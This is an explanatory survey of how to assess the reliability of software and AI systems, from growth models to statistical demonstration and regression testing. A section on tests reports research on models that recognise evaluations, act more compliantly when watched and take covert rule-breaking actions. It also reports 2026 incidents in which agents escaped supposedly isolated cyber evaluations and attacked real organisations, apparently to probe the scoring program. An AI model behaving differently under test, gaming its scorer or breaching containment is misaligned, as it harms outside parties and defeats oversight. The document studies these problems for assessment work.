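Sclar and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. According to Zhao's summary, changing the prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The format could also affect which of two models appeared better.

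Gupta more recently tested agents with reworded instructions and found a smaller effect, a fall of about nine percentage points. Comparing the two results does not show how much models have improved, because the tasks were different, and Sclar and colleagues reported the largest difference between formats while Gupta reported an average over rewritten instructions.

A reliability estimate also requires knowing how often real users choose each wording, which neither experiment measured. Suppose an agent succeeds 97% of the time with plain wording and 88% with unusual wording. If 70% of users write plainly, its overall success rate is 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 88%, or 94.3%. If only 30% do, it is 90.7%. Test cases drawn from users' actual messages already include this variation, and Zhao warns testers who use them not to count it a second time.

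Testers who have no such messages and invent alternative wordings need evidence that people write that way.

### Systems that recognise a test

A test can reproduce the demands of real use exactly and still mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

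In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 data sets and asked models to classify them. The score was the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

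The models in this experiment could often recognise a test when asked whether it was one, but the experiment did not establish whether they would consider this unprompted, or whether they would then act differently.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI, the evaluation group Apollo Research and other organisations trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

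If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate could be far below the rate in real use. For example, a model might break a rule in 10% of tasks that it treats as real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. The rate in real use is 10% if the model never mistakes a real task for a test.

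A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a test too pessimistic. If GPT-6 Astra recognised that the targets in the AI Security Institute's exercises were simulated, it may have attacked them more readily than it would attack real ones. Assessors can't correct the measured rate without knowing how often the model recognised the simulation and how that changed its behaviour.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested does not fully solve this problem, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make their cases harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building them from records of real tasks, although for agents the most convincing test environment is a real one. Testers can also compare test results with a sample of the system's behaviour in service.

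### Tests that cause harm

An agent in real use may have a working email account, internet access and permission to change important records. Testers who give it all of these can observe what it would really do, but its mistakes then affect real people. If they isolate it, they must replace other people's systems with imitations. These may lack the originals' faults and delays, and the agent may detect from them that it is being tested.

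In 2026, developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems from evaluations that were supposed to be contained. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and in August it reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The test itself therefore seems to have helped cause a failure that harmed an outside company.

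Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

These incidents show that agents can cause harm outside a test, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Calculating that rate would require the number of runs as well as the number of breaches. Cybersecurity evaluations also ask agents to attack systems, which most users never ask them to do.

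Measuring how often a harmful failure occurs in a live environment requires letting it happen. If an agent damages an outside system once in 10,000 tasks, testers would need an average of 10,000 tasks to see one such failure, and the damage would be real. For such failures, isolating the agent is worth the loss of realism, provided the barriers work even when the agent tries to get past them.

For less dangerous tasks, testers have intermediate options. They can let an agent read real records but send its changes to a copy, or have it propose actions while a person does the work. The second option uses real demands, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. If it proposes cancelling a customer's order and the person doesn't cancel it, the test will not show how the agent would have responded to the customer's complaint.

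## Estimating reliability while the system is still being changed

When tests reveal failures, programmers repair the faults that caused them, so the program that reaches users differs from the one that most of the tests ran on. An estimate that counts every recorded failure would make the final program look less reliable than it is, but using only the tests since the last repair might leave very little data. To avoid both problems, a reliability growth model fits a curve to the times at which failures occurred during debugging and extends the curve to predict later ones.

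Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes techniques for estimating reliability while a system is still being changed as sophisticated forms of extrapolation. They work only if the past trend continues, and a new debugging team or a batch of new features can interrupt it.

### Musa's basic execution time model

John Musa, who introduced the operational profile, published a simple growth model in 1975. It measures time in hours the program has run, because a program can't fail when it isn't running. The model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure in the next hour, and that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes one.

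If 100 equal faults together cause 10 failures an hour, each contributes 0.1, so the program will fail 5 times an hour when 50 faults remain. The failure intensity (the expected number of failures per hour) therefore falls in a straight line as failures occur:

λ = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀)

Here λ₀ is the intensity at the start, μ is the number of failures so far, and ν₀ is the number that would occur if testing went on forever.

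The decline slows over time, because a program that fails less often gives programmers fewer faults to repair. Failures accumulate at the rate λ, so the first equation implies that dλ/dt = −(λ₀/ν₀)λ. The intensity always shrinks in proportion to its current size, which makes the decline exponential:

λ(t) = λ₀e^(−λ₀t/ν₀)

Real repairs sometimes fail or introduce new faults. Musa allows for this with a fault-reduction factor, the average number of faults removed per failure. In Rushby's example, a program with 90 faults and a factor of 0.9 should fail 90/0.9 = 100 times in all. If it starts at 10 failures an hour, its failure intensity after 10 hours is 10 × e^(−1), or 3.68 an hour, and about 63 failures have occurred.

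Rearranging the second equation gives the further running time needed to reach a target:

additional time = (ν₀/λ₀) × ln(present intensity / target intensity)

Rushby's target is 0.000454 failures an hour, or one failure in about 2,200 hours. Reducing the rate from 3.68 failures an hour to that target takes 10 × ln(8,106), or about 90 hours, and 37 more failures. Nobody has watched the program run for 2,200 hours, so the claim that it has reached the target depends on the failure rate following the assumed curve.

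Before any failure data exist, engineers have to guess the starting values from the program itself. Rushby does this for a program of 20,000 lines. Earlier projects had about six faults per 1,000 lines at the same stage, which suggests 126 failures in all. The starting failure intensity also depends on the processor's speed and on how often running faulty code leads to a failure. If that frequency is average, the program starts at 6.8 failures an hour and takes 78 hours to reach 0.1 failures an hour. But the frequency varied by a factor of 7.5 between measured systems, and over this range the calculated time runs from 38 to 172 hours.

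### Other models and their assumptions

Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, lists several other growth models. Four of them show which assumptions researchers have tried to change.

| Model | How it differs from Musa's basic model |
|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda (1972) | The number of faults is fixed but unknown, and every repair is perfect, so the intensity drops by the same amount each time |
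| Littlewood–Verrall (1973) | The effect of each repair is uncertain, and a repair may make the program worse |
| Goel–Okumoto (1979) | The curve has the same shape, but time need not mean running time |
| Musa–Okumoto (1984) | Early repairs help more than later ones, so each failure lowers the intensity by a fixed percentage, and there is no final total of failures |

The choice of model can greatly change the predicted testing time, even when the models fit the same data. Suppose a program starts at 10 failures an hour and falls to 5 an hour after 50 failures. This should take 6.9 hours under Musa's basic model and 7.2 under Musa–Okumoto, so the failures recorded by then would give little reason to prefer either. But reaching 0.1 failures an hour should take 46 hours from the start of testing under the basic model and 714 under Musa–Okumoto.

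### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Adams's 1984 IBM study, which found these faults, is strong evidence against treating all faults as equal. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how often each fault caused a failure. In every product, between 31% and 34% of the faults were in the class whose faults caused failures least often. The table uses the figures for the first product, as Littlewood reproduces them. Each class's share of the failures is proportional to its share of the faults divided by its average time between failures.

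| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 2% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 10% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 13% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults cause about two thirds of the failures. Testers tend to find these faults first, so the early repairs bring most of the improvement. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

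Littlewood illustrates the result with a command-and-control system. After 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model estimated an average of 289 seconds until the next failure. After 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Testing had increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. In Rushby's example, by contrast, every additional 23 hours of testing makes failures ten times as rare, because Musa's basic model assumes that the last fault is no harder to find than the first.

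### How well the models predict

Rushby reported in 1988 that engineers had validated the basic model on many large projects. Littlewood, however, thinks that no model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a particular program.

Assessors can instead check the predictions as testing proceeds. After each failure, a model gives a time by which the next failure has a 50% chance of occurring. If the model is right, about half of the failures should occur before the predicted time. If 80% do, the model is too optimistic, and the assessor can correct its later predictions. Littlewood concluded in 1996 that, with such checks, assessors can usually get accurate figures and know that they deserve confidence, provided the required reliability is modest. One system he later described had reached about one failure per 100 hours of use, whereas flight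 controls on civil aircraft must have fewer than one per billion hours.

For safety-critical software, Littlewood considers the latest repair a more serious problem than the time required. A bad repair can do unlimited damage, and earlier failures give no information about its effect. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time it has run without failure since the repair.

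Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults repaired. Neither has any known faults left, but they would expect more failures only from the second. They also note that faults cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects, so a failure in one component is a reason to expect more in the same component. They know of no growth model that accounts for this clustering.

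### Rushby's three warning signs

Growth models need clear failures, a stable operational profile and a program that changes only through repairs. Rushby warned that AI development often lacks all three.

When failures are hard to recognise, a system can appear to improve when it hasn't. Testers of a diagnostic system will probably notice the absurd answers first, and programmers will repair those. Suppose the system keeps making 10 errors an hour, because new errors replace the repaired ones, but the share that testers recognise falls from 80% to 40%. The recorded failure intensity then falls from 8 an hour to 4, and the growth model predicts a further decline. The recorded intensity can also fall without any improvement in the system if users start to send easier requests.

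The model treats the expected total number of failures as constant, but continual changes to the system make it rise. The expert system R1, for example, tripled its number of rules in five months. New rules bring new faults and may stop older rules from firing.

In a rule base, though, people can at least identify the faulty rule. A neural network's wrong answer results from many parameters acting together, so there may be no separate defect to count or remove. Counting lines of code doesn't help either, because the code that runs the network can stay the same whatever the network has learned. Both of Musa's starting values therefore lose their usual meaning.

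### When retraining breaks what worked

A programmer who fixes a fault in ordinary code usually changes a few lines and often knows which inputs the change affects. Retraining a neural network can adjust every parameter, so it can change the network's answer to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reported failures.

Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong. After retraining, it gets 400 wrong, but 150 of those are cases it used to get right, so retraining fixed 250 cases and broke 150. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, which looks like ordinary reliability growth, but a customer whose work consists mainly of the 150 broken cases now has a much worse product.

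Researchers call each of the 150 a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of formerly correct cases that the new version gets wrong, here 150 out of 9,500, or 1.6%. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for such flips in real updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answered the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, but Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey. In an arithmetic problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen 3 gave the answer you would get by counting only one weekday.

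Sheng and Lu chose those examples to illustrate the problem, but their counts show that it was common. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks in each comparison, and the new ones failed 10 to 17 of those. In every comparison, then, the new model failed at least 8% of the tasks the old one had solved. The models always output the most probable next word or word fragment, so deliberate randomness doesn't explain these failures. Larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

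Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, using signs such as the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions was more often useful for code and harder mathematics. No sign was best for every update. A service could use these signs to send risky requests back to the old model, but Sheng and Lu tested this only as a proof of concept.

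Developers can also try to prevent flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several methods, including combining models, training the new model partly to imitate the old one, and setting a limit on the flip rate during training. Imitation may also teach the new model the old one's mistakes.

### Regression testing

In regression testing, testers repeat earlier tests after every change to check whether something that worked has broken. They may repeat all the tests or, less strictly, a selection that usually includes every test that once failed.

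Rushby describes how testers can save time by never repeating an input, which gets them to rare inputs sooner than ordinary use would. In one calculation, an hour of such testing covers as much as 10 to 20 hours of use. But he points out that this is much less attractive when a repair can introduce new faults, because the program may then fail on an input it handled correctly before.

Retraining makes the choice of tests especially important. In the example above, testers who repeat only the 500 failed cases will find that 250 still fail. If they assume that the other 9,500 still work, they will estimate the error rate at 2.5% when it is 4%. Testing a small random sample of the formerly correct cases may not reveal the mistake, since a sample of 100 has about a 20% chance of missing all 150 cases that retraining broke.

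*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that covers the main tasks and the failures seen so far. Testers run it whenever the language model, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. They look for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias, but allow the wording of responses to change. Developers have to keep these tests out of the training data, or the model may memorise the answers.

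### Different answers to the same request

Regression testing is simplest when an unchanged program gives the same result every time. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) questions whether the usual tools, which check that a website behaves as it did before, suit language models whose answers vary even for the same prompt.

Variation between runs creates false alarms. Suppose an agent succeeds on each of 200 tests 95% of the time. If testers run the set once before an update and once after, about 10 tests will pass the first time and fail the second, even if the update changed nothing. Real damage is also easy to miss. If the update lowers the success rate on one test from 95% to 75%, a single run before and after will show a pass and then a failure only 24% of the time. Testers therefore have to repeat each test and compare success rates, which multiplies the cost of testing.

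Some of the variation is deliberate, because most services select each word partly at random. Answers can still vary when the randomness is set to zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and found that the probabilities it assigned to possible next words kept fluctuating. The computer processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and this may change the rest of the answer.

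Conventional software can have a milder form of this problem. Littlewood notes that some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

### Changes that users don't hear about

Many companies use a language model that runs on another company's computers, so they may not know when to repeat their tests. The provider may retrain the model, compress it to save money or edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every request. Chauvin and colleagues report that the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. Two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

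To find out how common changes are, the group monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, every hour for more than four months. They requested one word or word fragment at a time and recorded the probabilities of the most likely candidates. They then tested statistically whether the average probabilities had moved by more than their usual fluctuation. They found 37 likely changes, on 29 of the endpoints.

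In experiments with models that the group had altered, this method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities. For the others, users can compare samples of the text they generate, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also studies how to detect changes from a model's answers alone.

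A detected change isn't necessarily harmful. New hardware can shift the probabilities without making the answers worse, and Chauvin and colleagues did not try to separate the causes. The method is therefore best used as a cheap way for a company to decide when to run its regression tests.

### Growth models for machine learning

Researchers have begun to collect the failure data on AI software that Rushby could not find in 1988. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) presents a repository of such data and describes growth models that account for outside conditions. These models still assume that endless testing would reveal a finite number of failures, which is hard to justify if each round of retraining can create new ones. The paper also describes resilience models, in which performance can fall after a disruption and recover after a repair. This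 pattern seems closer to what happens when developers retrain a model.

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reviews eight growth models and forecasts outages of machine-learning services. Outages are much easier to forecast than wrong answers, because nobody disputes that an outage happened and engineers can often repair the cause without retraining a model. Good forecasts of outages would therefore be weak evidence that growth models can forecast wrong answers.

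### What a new version can inherit

Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data. Zhao counts the model's parameters, the system prompt, document retrieval, filters and request routing as part of the assessed version of a language-model service. He also separates changes to the service from changes in how people use it and changes in how assessors judge it, because each can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

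Developers can reuse the test cases, reference labels and operational profile for a new version if the task and its users stay the same. They generally can't reuse the verdicts on the old version's answers. But if the change is a new filter that only blocks certain answers, they can apply it to the old version's stored answers and count how many errors it stops and how many good answers it blocks.

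After retraining, the value of the old results depends on how many cases changed outcome. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier example are a random sample of real use, and testers can judge the new version on only 1,000 of them. If they ignore the old results, they will measure an error rate of about 4% on average, and this estimate will typically be off by 0.62 percentage points. They could instead start from the old rate of 5% and use the 1,000 cases only to estimate the change. On average they will find 25 repaired cases and 15 broken ones, a net improvement of one point. But this estimate will still typically be off by about 0.63 points, so using the old results does not make it more accurate.

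If retraining had repaired 100 of the 10,000 cases and broken none, the error rate would also have fallen to 4%. Estimating only the change would then give a typical error of about 0.36 points. Without the old results, the testers would have to judge about 3,000 cases instead of 1,000 to get that precision.

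## Demonstrating the reliability of a fixed version

Once developers stop changing a program, every test applies to the version that users will get. Assessors no longer need to extrapolate a trend, and they can do the basic calculation on a pocket calculator.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Testers draw demands independently from the operational profile and judge each result with an oracle they trust completely. A program that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands passes each test with probability 0.999, and passes n tests in a row with probability 0.999^n. The hospital wants such a program to have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

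0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The testers therefore need 2,995 demands without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The confidence level means that a program with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the program has a 95% probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on what the assessors knew beforehand.

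Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the target failure probability. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The same rule holds for a program that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate. To claim a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand computers.

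Raising the confidence takes fewer extra demands than making a stronger claim. Confidence of 99% requires 4,603 demands, about one and a half times as many as 95% requires. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the figure as 4,602. That matches a slightly different calculation, which starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely.

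A program that meets the hospital's requirement can easily fail this test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 demands is twice as reliable as the hospital requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. Developers who want to be likely to pass therefore need a program much more reliable than they intend to claim.

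### When one test fails

If the testers are willing to accept one failure, they need the probability of zero or one failures to be at most 5%:

0.999^n + n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 4,742, so allowing for one failure adds 1,747 demands.

The testers have to choose between the two rules before they start. If they plan for 2,995 demands and extend the test to 4,742 only after seeing a failure, a bad program gets two chances to pass. Under this plan, a program with exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand will pass about 7.6% of the time.

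They also have to leave the program alone, because repairing the fault would restart the count.

### Surviving as long again

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a period of operation without failure implies about the next period. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor assigns a prior probability to each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives.

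They first considered an assessor with almost no prior knowledge, who favours no failure rate over any other. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor's probability that the program will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. The formula requires less testing for shorter periods of operation, so 990 failure-free hours are enough for a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight.

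A single failure squares the program's probability of running for a given further period without failure. If it failed once during its 1,000 hours, its chance of running another 1,000 without failure drops from 50% to 25%, and it has an even chance of running only 414 more hours without failure.

An assessor with prior knowledge can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the test then contributes little. In their example, the assessor wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving that long, and passing the test raises the chance to 50%.

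The obvious way to justify such a prior is to show that the developers' methods have worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, an assessor with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, the assessor should still give the new program a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. They add that this is probably optimistic, since a new project always differs from the old ones and developers seldom have quantitative evidence that the earlier ones succeeded. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

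Extremely reliable software may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this by operating a great many switches, whereas an assessor has to decide before a system enters service.

Other writers had credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Two decades after first writing on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that assessors can collect about it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. Running more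 tests on the same equipment does not reduce that doubt.

### Voting between several versions

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

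They found one exception. If a system receives only one demand a day and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, testers can go through demands far faster than they arrive in service. The first failure is then expected after 1.3 years of testing. Testers of a flight-control program can't save time this way, because the program reads its inputs ten times a second or more.

The standard way to build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts is to install several and take a majority vote. The same approach seems to work for software. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the answer that at least two versions give. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system's failure probability is about 1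 in 100 million per hour. Testers could establish each version's failure rate with about 3 million failure-free executions, which would take five weeks at that speed.

Butler and Finelli point out that if failures aren't independent, the same three versions could give a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

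One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can still make errors on the same inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, a majority vote among three versions would fail on about 3 inputs in a million. If they are independent only within the hard inputs, the vote fails on 2.8% of those, or 280 inputs in a million overall. Voting then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6, rather than more than 300.

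Testers would struggle to measure how often versions fail together in a very reliable system, because those joint failures are as rare as the system's own failures. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An assessor who took that as evidence that the versions fail independently would claim a rate of 3 failures in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low. Voting may still be a good design, but it is hard to show how reliable it makes the system.

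### Starting from an expert's confidence

Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of priors. Experts can rarely give a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to state one claim and their confidence in it, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005." Conservative Bayesian inference then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

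Before any testing, the worst case is a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the program fails on every demand. The probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.010495, 21 times the expert's figure. A few successful tests rule out a program that always fails, so the worst case becomes milder.

This method can never support a figure below 0.0005, however many tests the program passes, because the expert has given no reason to believe in a lower one. The expert can remove this limit by also stating a probability that the program has no faults. The table applies the group's formulas to an expert who is 99% sure of the original claim. In the second column, the expert is also 90% sure that the program has no faults.

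| Failure-free demands | Worst-case failure probability, no belief in perfection | Worst-case failure probability, 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010045 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000032 |

The number of demands falls from 2,995 to fifty because of the expert's 99%, which somebody has to justify with evidence other than these tests. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably believe a program is perfect if it is very simple and mathematicians have verified parts of it. Nobody could believe this of an image classifier that is already known to make mistakes, so its assessors can use only the first column.

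The bound also applies only to the next demand. An assessor who wants the probability that the software will handle the next 10,000 demands without failure has to work out the worst case separately, because the prior that gives the lowest probability for one demand may not give the lowest for many.

The group formalised an argument that engineers had already made informally. In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts could not agree that the software for shutting down the Sizewell B reactor would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

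### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have probably had more real-world use than any other safety-critical AI system. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as for the hospital's program, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than those drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

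That distance is enough only if the fleet has a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock estimated that measuring the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before the cars went on sale.

Commercial services have since driven distances of the first kind but not the second. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

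At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet of exactly average danger would have a 25% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would therefore be weak evidence about the fleet's death rate. Injuries are much more common, so they give a firmer comparison in far fewer miles. Whether fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths depends on whether the cars' rare failures resemble human ones, because a car that avoids ordinary collisions could still have an unusual weakness that causes fatal ones.

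Waymo also changed its software as the miles accumulated. The total mileage is good evidence about how Waymo develops and supervises its cars, but the current version has driven only part of it. An assessor who counts all the miles towards the current version assumes that no update made the software worse.

### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

Image classifiers raise a different difficulty, since testers can produce new images cheaply but someone has to label them. Zhao helped to develop a method for this, the division of inputs into small cells that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* describes. For each cell, the method estimates how often the classifier is wrong there and weights that figure by the cell's share of real use:

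failure rate = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × failure rate inside it)

Real images that belong in different classes always seem to differ by at least a certain amount. If the cells are smaller than that, every input in a cell should have the same correct label. Testers can then use the label of one cat photograph for thousands of slightly altered copies and automatically count the classifier's mistakes on them.

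Many cells contain no labelled example. For these, the method takes random inputs from the cell and adopts the label that the classifier gives most often. This is a serious weakness, because a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell will appear to be right.

In the main worked example, each input is a point on a square, and the method divides the square into 62,500 cells. The classifier got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, but the method estimated a failure rate of 0.49%. If the test points are typical of real use, as the method assumes, the two figures should be close. The researchers attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, meaning its answers seldom change when an input changes slightly. Undetected mistakes in the empty cells may also contribute.

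The method gave higher figures for real images. For handwritten digits, the ordinary error rate was 2.35% and the estimate 3.65%. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they were 8.5% and 23.4%. Slight alterations to the images often caused these classifiers to make mistakes, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed. Only the most probable cells could be examined, so the estimates do not cover all possible images.

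The method's calculation of an estimate's precision assumes that the errors in the cells' estimates are independent. Suppose 100 equally likely cells each have an estimate that is typically off by one percentage point. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the overall estimate is typically off by 0.1 points. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by one point. The researchers concede that independence is "hard to justify in practice". Errors in the cells' probabilities can't be exactly independent, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

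The fuller account in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* estimates a failure rate of 0.4891% for the points on the square, with 97.5% confidence that the rate is below 0.4899%. The published variance, 0.000004, gives this narrow margin only if it is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit is about 0.88%. Neither limit accounts for the possibility that the labels in the empty cells are wrong, which may be the largest uncertainty.

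### Language models, alone and in groups

HIP-LLM, the method used to compare GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on different mixes of questions, applies the same kind of weighting to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the standard definition of reliability, which here means the probability of completing a given number of tasks without a failure. This is a much stricter measure than an average score, since a model that succeeds on 88.8% of a user's tasks has only about a 30% chance of completing ten in a row.

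The name stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". The hierarchy divides tasks into domains such as coding and law, and divides coding further into, say, Python and C++. Results in Python influence the estimate for C++, which helps when there are few C++ tests, but results in coding do not influence the estimate for law.

The imprecise part of HIP-LLM replaces a single prior with a set of priors. Suppose a model fails 3 of 10 tasks. One assessor's prior counts as much as two extra tests with a failure rate of 20%, which gives an estimate of (3 + 0.4)/12, or 28%. Another assessor's prior has the same weight but a failure rate of 80%, which gives 38%. HIP-LLM would report the range from 28% to 38%. The range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior, and it narrows as tests accumulate.

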